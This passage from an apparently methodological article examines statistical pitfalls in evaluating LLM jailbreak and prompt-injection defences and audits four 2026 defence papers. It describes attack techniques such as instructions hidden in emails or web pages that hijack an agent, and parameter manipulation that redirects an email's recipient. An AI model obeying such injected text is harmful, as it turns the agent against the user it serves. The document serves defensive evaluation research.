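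Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the false positive rate. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated 12 ways of turning a non-significant result into a significant one. In one of them, a researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports any that is significant. About 40% of these simulated studies found an effect that didn't exist, and larger samples didn't lower that rate. Stefan and Schönbrodt add that researchers can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Most data allow several reasonable analyses, and it is easy to justify the one that gave a significant result.

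### Where selection enters a defence paper

| Choice | How results can influence it |
|---|---|
| Layer and steering strength | The group tries a grid on the test requests and keeps the lowest ASR |
| Number of features | It shifts 10, 20, 50 and 100 features and reports the best |
| Checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) | It keeps the copy that resists the test attacks best |
| Judge | It scores the replies with several judges and reports the one that favours D |
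| Attack list | It drops an attack under which D loses |
| Baseline settings | It stops tuning B1 once D is ahead |
| Number of requests | It adds requests until p falls below 0.05 |

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of research, provides 12 attacks and 13 judges. A researcher who picks six attacks and one judge can choose from 924 sets of attacks and about 12,000 combinations overall.

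The choice of judge is especially risky because a defence can change the kind of text the judge has to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that Circuit Breakers trains models to produce meaningless text when they process unsafe content, which may make judges less accurate, although the study didn't test this. A group that picks the judge that gives D its best result may be picking the one whose errors favour D.

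### The lowest of 20 settings

Suppose that all 20 settings of D have a true ASR of 20%, the same as B1, and that their results are independent. The number of failures X in 200 requests then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 40. The lowest of the 20 counts is above k only if all 20 are, so its expected value is

Σ P(X > k)²⁰, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

This comes to just under 30 failures, an ASR of 14.9%. On average, the reported setting therefore appears to reduce the ASR by 26% from B1's true rate of 20%, although no setting is better than B1. There is also a 58% chance that at least one setting is significantly below 20% in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

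With five settings the lowest ASR would average about 17%, and with 100 settings about 13%. In practice the settings would use the same requests and many of the same features, so their results would be correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest ASR among 20 settings would average a little over 16%, which would still look like a reduction of about 18%.

The group can remove the bias by running the winning setting, unchanged, on 200 new requests. Whichever setting won, its true ASR is 20%, so its expected ASR on the new requests is also 20% and its expected reduction is zero. The chance of a false positive goes back to at most 5%, because the group now runs one test on data that played no part in the choice. If some settings really are better than others, the new test estimates the winner's real advantage without the part that came from luck in the first test.

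### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues measured it on public leaderboards, where the "settings" are competing models and the winner has the highest score. They estimate the bias with a bootstrap, which for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks with replacement and find the model with the highest score on them.
2. Subtract that model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
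3. Average the result over 5,000 draws and multiply it by √(268/500), because a smaller set of tasks is noisier than the full benchmark.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because, in full-sized draws, gaps that arise by chance between nearly equal models would be about as large as the noise and would partly count as real differences in the bootstrap.

This correction lowers the score of the two tied leaders by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. New models raised the top score 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

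Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's score differed from its held-out score by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks before correction and 0.73 points after. The method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

The same bootstrap could correct the lowest ASR among D's 20 settings, but only if the group kept the results for all 20. A reader who sees one setting can't apply it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many unreported attempts a result could survive. Its reference case is Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one leaderboard before a release. Since variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, 27 of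 them require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are, which outsiders can't measure either.

The Bonferroni rule gives a rough version of this calculation. D's p-value against B1 is 0.014, which becomes 0.042 when multiplied by three and 0.056 when multiplied by four. The result is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if at most three settings of D were tried, unless the reader assumes something about their correlation. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support, even assuming no hidden attempts.

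### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

Selection can also affect the explanation of why a defence works. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would reach the same conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to supply the right name to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and which metric to evaluate the circuit with, and took each option from a published implementation.

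The plan, registered before the main run, covered 18,480 combinations of these options, called specifications. One method for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the preset threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves.

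Two specifications picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was that the behaviour is in the early layers (41.1% of specifications), followed by the claim that it is in the late layers (28.5%). An analyst who preferred either answer could find thousands of defensible analyses to support it. The choice of evaluation metric had the most influence, but 59.4% of pairs with the same metric still disagreed. Standardising any other single choice left the disagreement rate above 70%.

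Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information, but not enough for two analysts to be confident that they will agree.

Mahale computes no p-value across specifications because they form a designed grid, not an independent sample. Adding options to the grid would produce more specifications without new information about the model, so a test that treated each specification as an observation could make almost any difference significant. The confidence intervals come from resampling specifications and apply only to this grid.

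The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale does not say whether the result holds for larger models. One of the four metrics also accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications. For D, the finding, like the low overlap between repeated circuits, matters more for the explanation than for the ASR. It also suggests that the group had far more than 20 versions of D to choose from.

### Separate requests

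The simplest remedy is to tune on one set of requests and test on another, as for the choice of features, but this reduces statistical power when requests are scarce. If the group splits its 200 requests in half, its power to detect an 8-point lead over B1 falls from 75% to 46%. The group can also use the test half only once, because if it adjusts D after a disappointing result, those requests become tuning data.

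Repeated splitting uses the data more fully. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take a fixed shortlist of prompts, weight them using half of the questions, score them on the other half, and average over ten random splits. In one set of 44 comparisons on mathematics problems, reporting the best prompt's score on all the questions instead gave results 3.1 points higher on average. Not all of that gap is selection bias, because the best prompt may really be better than the average prompt, and their reference score is close to the average prompt's. Their weighting gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about a tenth more weight. For D, averaging over splits would estimate how well the group's selection procedure works, which is not quite the same as how well the final version works.

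### Written plans

A registered plan fixes the choices in the table above before the group sees any test results. It should specify the main claim, the baselines and their settings, the attacks, the judge, the test, the number of requests, and how to handle replies the judge can't grade. The plan takes little time to write. Its main drawback is that a good idea that comes up later counts as exploratory until the group tests it on new data.

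Most plans change after they are written. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, point out that a plan for a software experiment is partly code, and code has bugs. In the three studies they examined, researchers made repairs without changing any data already collected or any criterion for judging the results. Two repairs changed registered design settings, but the researchers made them before collecting data and gave written reasons. Mahale's log also records the date of each change and, most importantly for readers, whether the decision came before or after the affected result.

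A small change to a planned analysis can affect the result. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice that models withhold, includes a table comparing the registered analyses with those the study ran. The plan was to average scores by scenario and leave out empty replies. The study instead analysed individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score. Without the table, readers would not know that under the registered analysis the main prediction held for five of six models, and that GPT-5.2 missed significance with p = 0.08.

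Jailbreak datasets are public, so a group can run the whole experiment before registering it. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two text-labelling tasks where there was no real effect, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other. In their registered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

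In the larger comparison, more than a quarter of the false effects carried over to another model, so testing on a new model doesn't replace a correction or a test on new requests. The group would also have to wait for a new model with downloadable weights and repeat its search for features by a fixed procedure. Even if D works on the original model, it might fail on the new one only because the method doesn't carry over.

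### Reporting every setting

The group can also publish the ASR for all 20 settings, whether or not it registered a plan. If they range from 12% to 14%, the choice of setting hardly matters. If one is at 12% and the rest are near 20%, the 12% is probably luck or depends on very precise tuning. The runs are already done, so reporting them mostly takes space in an appendix. A full table also lets readers correct for the number of settings tried, which here means multiplying D's p-value of 0.014 by 20 to get 0.28.

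This helps only if the group includes its failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns that reporting can be biased towards either attacks or defences. It notes that academic papers may favour attacks that worked, while developers' reports may emphasise defences and leave out attacks that nobody ran. It recommends registering both attacks and defences and keeping null results.

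### Looking before the end

Stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 is selection too, because the group chooses the sample size at which D looks best. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, found that researchers analysed results before the trial ended in 33 of 40 cancer trials, and that most trials had no rule for when to stop. Pocock also calculated how often repeated testing would produce a significant difference between two equally good treatments, and how strict each test must be to keep that rate at 5%.

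| Planned looks | False positive rate with 0.05 at each look | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

If the group had planned to test D against B1 after every 40 requests, the final p-value of 0.014 would be barely significant, but it would not be significant if they had planned to test after every 20. The group has to set the maximum number of these tests in advance.

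The group can check the results after every request if it measures the evidence as a gambler's running total. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed fraction λ of the total on each request. If only B1 fails, the total is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only D fails, it is multiplied by 1 − λ, and otherwise it stays the same. If D is no better than B1, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the total can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The group can therefore claim that D is better as soon as the total reaches 20.

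Khosravi and Huo built their ranking method on such bets, averaging over several values of λ. In a simulation with six equally good models and 200 looks, standard methods produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.6% for theirs.

The drawback is that this method requires stronger evidence than an ordinary test. After 27 requests in D's favour and 11 against, the average total with the default values of λ is 10.9. The group could not yet claim a win unless the total had reached 20 earlier, although the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.007. If D kept winning at the same rate, the total would reach 20 after about 245 requests. The list of defences has to stay fixed, and the requests have to come in random order. The group also can't retune D halfway through, because the earlier bets were on a different defence.

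### Attacks adapted to one side

An attacker who knows about a defence can adjust to it, so good evaluations include attacks adapted to the defence under test. Adapting an attack means searching for the version with the highest attack success rate (ASR). If evaluators do this for only one defence in a comparison, its ASR rises relative to the others for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested defences on 300 harmful requests, once with fixed prompts and once with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts per request. These are some of the results:

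| Model and defence | ASR with fixed prompts | ASR with adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user's text marked as data | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

Suppose marking the text as data were the new defence, and its designers adapted attacks to the reminder but not to their own method. They would report 7.0% against 16.3%, a 9-point lead, although their defence is 15 points worse when both face the adaptive attacker. The opposite mistake can hide a real improvement. If only the layered defence faced adapted attacks, its 45.0% would look worse than the 34.0% for no defence, although it is 29 points better under equal conditions. Both misleading gaps would be significant with 300 requests.

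The imbalance can arise unintentionally. Researchers have had time to design attacks against well-known baselines such as Circuit Breakers, but nobody outside the group has yet tried to break D. A list of published attacks may therefore include attacks adapted to some of the baselines but none adapted to D.

Using only fixed attacks treats all the defences equally but may not show how well they resist an attacker who adapts. The two defences on Llama were indistinguishable under fixed prompts (p = 0.64), but one turned out to be about twice as easy to defeat. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, the highest ASR for each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones.

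A fair comparison gives the attacker the same procedure, number of attempts and stopping rule against every defence. The number of attempts may matter most, because on a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker that never saw the model's replies defeated the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for one that did and 11 for the fixed prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card for eight full runs, so D and four baselines would take roughly 100 hours at that rate. Attacks that people adapt by hand are harder to equalise, because the group knows D's weak points best but has the least reason to exploit them. An outside team given the same time for each defence would help. If the group can adapt attacks to only one defence, it should choose D, because any lead that remains will underestimate D's advantage.

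## Published comparisons checked against these steps

This section applies these steps to four papers from 2026. Two compare an interpretability-based defence with many baselines, one audits existing defences, and one steers a model to find the point that determines whether it follows an attacker's instruction.

### CC-Delta: 9,696 prompts from 808 requests

Assogba and colleagues took 288 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 520 from AdvBench and applied 12 attacks to each, giving 9,696 prompts. They ran a thirteenth attack, PAIR, separately. They used half of the requests for training and half for testing. The test half contains 4,848 prompts but only 404 requests. If results for the same request had a correlation of 0.4, the 4,848 prompts would carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. They built the defence from only five of the 12 attacks, so the test also shows how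 well it works against the other seven.

To choose features, they ran one-sided Wilcoxon tests in both directions on the change in each feature between a bare request and the same words inside an attack template. They applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% for each direction, so the false discovery rate for the combined list could be as high as 10%. The tests treat 2,020 pairs as independent although these come from 404 requests and five templates, which probably selects too many features. This matters little for the defence, which uses only the features with the largest standardised median shifts. Testing still helped, because on Llama-3.1-8B, ranking features by the size of their shift without testing them gave a clearly worse trade-off between safety and usefulness.

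CC-Delta has two settings, the number of features and the steering strength. Assogba and colleagues set several limits on lost utility, and for each limit they chose the safest combination of settings that kept the drops in exam accuracy, instruction following and fluency each within it. They applied the same rule to two steering baselines that don't use an SAE, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and LinearAcT, which makes the comparison much fairer than one at arbitrary settings.

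The CC-Delta paper doesn't state which requests were used to choose the settings for CC-Delta and CAA. It mentions validation data for choosing the layer, but describes only a training half and a test half. If the settings were chosen on the test half, CC-Delta had more chances to score well by luck, because it has two settings to vary and CAA has one. The bias would probably be a point or two at most.

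The table gives the safety score (100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies) and then the average of the three utility measures. The steering methods are allowed to lose up to 10 points.

| Defence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
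| CAA | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| LinearAcT | 56.2 / 72.5 | 60.9 / 82.5 | not reported | 68.8 / 81.6 |
| Safety reminder | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

Neither the main text nor the appendices give intervals or tests for this comparison. However, each request's average score lies between 0 and 1, so with 404 requests the standard error of a difference between two defences can't exceed about 3.5 points unless their results are negatively correlated. CC-Delta's 13-point lead over CAA on Qwen is therefore too large to be noise. The 6.7-point lead on Llama is about two standard errors even in this worst case, so it is probably real. Without the request-level data, we can't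 tell whether the 2.9-point lead on Gemma-2-2B is real. The 0.4-point lead on Gemma-2-9B is almost certainly too small to distinguish from zero.

Assogba and colleagues claim that CC-Delta "clearly outperforms" steering without an SAE on all four models. At this utility limit, the scores don't support this claim for Gemma-2-9B. The Llama result also warrants caution, because the CAA setting that met the limit gave the same safety as no defence, and a finer grid of strengths might have included a better one. The PAIR evidence is stronger. With a limit of 25 points, CC-Delta led CAA by 12 to 48 points, depending on the model.

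CC-Delta doesn't beat every baseline, and Assogba and colleagues don't claim that it does. On Llama, the safety reminder and Circuit Breakers score higher than CC-Delta on both safety and utility, as does latent adversarial training on Qwen. In an appendix, a commercial moderation filter that screens the prompts scores between 79 and 84 on safety, well above CC-Delta's scores in the table. The filter's effect on utility is unknown, because Assogba and colleagues assigned it the undefended model's utility, which ignores any harmless prompts it would block. CC-Delta can reach higher safety scores than the filter, but only with larger losses of utility.

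They checked over-refusal separately with 16,072 prompts per condition, far more than the few hundred that a 3-point margin usually needs.

The paper has no control with random features. Such a control would be easy to run, because Assogba and colleagues prove that at fixed settings the whole SAE procedure amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations. They could add random vectors of the same length instead. They are cautious about what the features mean. On Llama, the top feature often responds to text about free speech and assembly, and they found no pattern in the second feature.

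### CounterSteer: gates, single-pass tests and 26 comparisons

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) presents a steering defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The defence subtracts a fixed direction from the activations for all retrieved text. Russinovich fitted a separate direction for each of five models.

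A candidate direction had to meet criteria set beforehand. Subtracting it had to make the model follow fewer injected instructions, and adding it had to make the model follow more, without the model ceasing to act. One candidate failed because, although it separated attacks cleanly, the attack success rate stayed at about 30% when Russinovich steered with it. Four models passed both the subtraction and addition tests. On the fifth, Gemma-4-31B, attacks already succeeded every time, so no direction could raise the rate.

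Russinovich tuned the defence on development data and ran each final test once. The plans have cryptographic hashes, but no third party timestamped them. The single-run rule was useful when a rival version of the defence halved the ASR on one development set, from 12.6% to 6.3% (p = 0.031). In the final test, the rival failed on 4 of 24 samples and the existing version on 1, so Russinovich rejected the rival. Those counts give a p-value of at least 0.25, so they show that the rival's advantage did not recur, but not that it was worse. The paper also reports the size of the search, which covered at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 variants for the model gpt-oss-20b.

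Most rates have Wilson intervals. On Gemma, 2 of 52 attempts to manipulate a tool's inputs succeeded, an attack success rate of 3.8%. The interval extends to 13%, and Russinovich points out that only the estimate meets a 5% threshold.

The main comparison consists of 26 sets of runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. Each set tests one defence on the same 180 cases, alongside its own undefended run. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, leaving out a filter that removes most of the agent's tools:

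| Defence | Injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks retrieved text as data) | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| Safety reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| CachePrune (edits the model's stored context) | 21.6% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard-2 (filter) | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
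| AGRI (a probe triggers protective reasoning) | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| DeBERTa (filter) | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 1.1% | 58.2% |

CounterSteer doesn't have the lowest ASR. Russinovich claims only that no other tested defence that avoids retraining was more secure without losing more usefulness, at least on the more capable models. Nearly all the McNemar tests in this comparison compare a defence with no defence, so they don't test that claim directly.

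Five of the baselines kept at least 85% of the harmless tasks, and PromptGuard-2 is the strongest of them. It let through 36 of 176 injections and CounterSteer let through 16, so a rough, unpaired test on the published counts gives p = 0.003. All five comparisons would therefore pass the all-or-nothing rule, although the 85% cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. CounterSteer differs from AGRI by 3 points on injections and 13 points on harmless tasks, but neither difference would be significant, and there were only about 50 harmless tasks for each defence.

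That check wrongly treats the cases as independent. Nine user tasks supply 36 of the 180 cases, and in the main run on gpt-oss-20b they account for all 14 injections that got past CounterSteer. If every task supplied four cases that always had the same outcome, the standard errors would double and the p-value against PromptGuard-2 would rise to about 0.13. CounterSteer's advantage over no defence, 70 cases against 1, would still be clearly significant.

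The p-values for the 26 sets are not corrected for multiple comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, CounterSteer cut the rate of successful injections from 10% to 5% (p = 0.022), which would not be significant under Holm's procedure across all 26 sets. But the claim that CounterSteer works on all five models requires only that each model's test be significant at 0.05, and all five are. The Llama result is still the weak point of that claim, because a second run on different hardware gave p = 0.065.

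The evidence on usefulness is weaker than the evidence on security. Gemma completed all 56 harmless tasks without the defence and 52 with it, a loss that Russinovich reports as not significant. The 95% interval for the share of tasks lost reaches 17%, so the result does not show non-inferiority with a margin of 3 or even 10 percentage points.

Russinovich also ran the same adaptive attacker, with six rounds of rewriting, against all the main defences. On gpt-oss-20b it succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 53% against PromptGuard-2, 17.5% against CounterSteer and 14% against AGRI, which again did slightly better than CounterSteer. PromptGuard-2's good result under fixed attacks therefore depended heavily on which attacks were used, much more than CounterSteer's did.

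The control uses too few random directions. On one set of 141 samples, the fitted direction lowered the ASR to 2.6%, against 19.1% for a matched random direction. It ranked ahead of all seven random directions, but the resulting p-value of 0.125 is the lowest possible with seven draws. More draws would be worthwhile because the ASR under random directions ranged from 0% to 48% on the data used for fitting. Two random directions also reduced usefulness more than the fitted one did, so much of the loss probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

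### What 18 samples can show

CounterSteer is weakest against parameter manipulation, in which the agent does what the user asked but with a value the attacker chose, such as the address an email goes to. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of this attack on each of 18 samples, or 432 attempts per defence.

| Defence | Attempts that succeeded | Samples that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 18 of 18 |
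| Spotlighting | 59.5% | 18 of 18 |
| CachePrune | 60.4% | 17 of 18 |
| CounterSteer | 30.3% | 13 of 18 |
| SecAlign (retrains the model) | 0.2% | 1 of 18 |

Spotlighting and CachePrune both lower the attack success rate per attempt, with McNemar p-values below 0.00001, but an attacker who can try all 24 wordings would still succeed on almost every sample. The p-values treat the 432 attempts as independent. If p were exactly 0.00001, a correlation of 0.2 between a sample's 24 differences would raise it to 0.06. A sign-flip test that treats each sample as one unit could give a p-value below 0.00001 only if the attack success rate fell on all 18 samples.

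Russinovich recognised this problem and repeated the comparisons using each sample's average success rate. The rate was 29 to 41 points lower with CounterSteer than with no defence, spotlighting or CachePrune, with p-values of at most 0.0017. Eighteen samples are therefore enough to show that CounterSteer makes each attempt less likely to work.

The 18 samples are too few to show a difference in the share of samples that fail at least once. Five samples failed without a defence but not with CounterSteer, and a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. The comparison with spotlighting gives the same result, and the p-value against CachePrune is at least 0.125. The Wilson interval for CounterSteer's 13 out of 18 runs from 49% to 88%. If the true rates match the observed ones, a study of this size has a 38% chance of reaching the six samples needed for significance, and about 27 samples would raise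 that chance to 80%.

SecAlign's advantage over CounterSteer is large enough to be significant even with 18 samples (p < 0.002). However, SecAlign's training included the kinds of wording used in the search, so its result may not extend to other wordings.

### Thirty cells without an adjustment

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences that work on the prompt rather than on the model's activations. They tested five of them on six models with 100 single-turn jailbreak prompts, and compared each of the 30 defence-model pairs with the same model undefended. The sixth defence monitors longer conversations. They wrote down how they expected each defence to fail before looking at the results, and they state that they did not adjust for multiple comparisons across the 30 pairs.

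Pratap and colleagues' headline example is SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the characters in a prompt. On Phi-4, it raised the number of successful jailbreaks from 24 to 38 (p ≈ 0.03). They picked this result because it had the largest increase, and its p-value is well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 tests. They call it the largest single-turn effect in the study, but under another defence Granite's attack success rate fell by 28 points, from 56% to 28% (p ≈ 0.00006), an improvement that would remain significant after the correction.

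The tests are also unpaired, although every defence was evaluated on the same prompts. Depending on how the 24 and 38 successes overlap, an exact McNemar test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.10. Pratap and colleagues have released their records, so anyone can run this test.

Eleven of the 30 cells have a higher ASR with a defence than without one, which the audit presents as harm done by the defences. Five of the 11 are for perplexity filtering and Erase-and-Check. As the audit describes them, these two only decide whether to block a prompt, so they can't make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek-r1's ASR rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check. An 11 to 0 split has an exact p-value of 0.001, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold. The most likely explanations are randomness in the replies, errors by the judge or some difference in the setup. A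 second run of the undefended models would have shown how much the ASR varies from run to run.

### A direction that does not transfer

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a signal that researchers can read inside a model can also be used to change its behaviour. A probe distinguished instructions from data with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers reversed the link between a text's role and quotation marks. A classifier that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

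They then took 100 pairs of prompts that called for different tools and copied part of the activation from one prompt to the other. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, copying only the part along the role direction changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying only the rest changed it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, copying the role part never changed the choice, although a probe could detect the role there. A defence built at the layer where a probe works best could therefore have no effect.

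Yu and colleagues used more varied controls than most defence papers do. When they copied the internal state from a hijacked agent run into runs that had resisted injection, the ASR rose to 65%. With a random direction, a random state or a different token position, it was between 5% and 8%. They used separate runs for finding directions and for testing, and fixed the settings in advance. They compared positions with exact McNemar tests and resampled whole runs to calculate their intervals.

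Directions learned from one source of injected text, such as Slack messages, transferred poorly to other sources, so a claim about a defence's features should name the sources on which it was tested. Even the larger test sets have only 240 runs. If two conditions disagreed on 19% of those runs, as D and B1 do, and the observed difference between them was zero, the true effect could still be more than 5 percentage points in either direction.

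### The four papers step by step

| Step | Assogba and colleagues | Russinovich | Pratap and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A trade-off as good as or better than steering without an SAE | No defence without retraining is more secure at a lower cost in usefulness | Defences fail when attacks break their assumptions | A readable signal need not be a usable one |
| Unit | 404 test requests with 12 prompts each | Mostly the case; the sample for repeated attempts | The prompt, but unpaired | The agent run |
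| Level | 5% FDR for features; no tests between defences | 0.05 in effect | 0.05 in effect | 95% intervals and two-sided tests |
| Target | Limits on lost utility, none on ASR | An ASR below 5% in one test; only the estimate meets it | Any change from no defence | Any change in behaviour |
| Correction | Benjamini-Hochberg for features | None for the 26 AgentDojo sets | None across 30 cells, as stated | Separate tests for each question |
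| Random control | Other ways of choosing features, but no random ones | Seven random directions, p = 0.125 | Not applicable | Random directions, states and positions |
| Held-out data | Half the requests and seven attacks; data for choosing settings not stated | One pass on each test set | Default settings; predictions written first | Separate runs, with new attack families in some tests |
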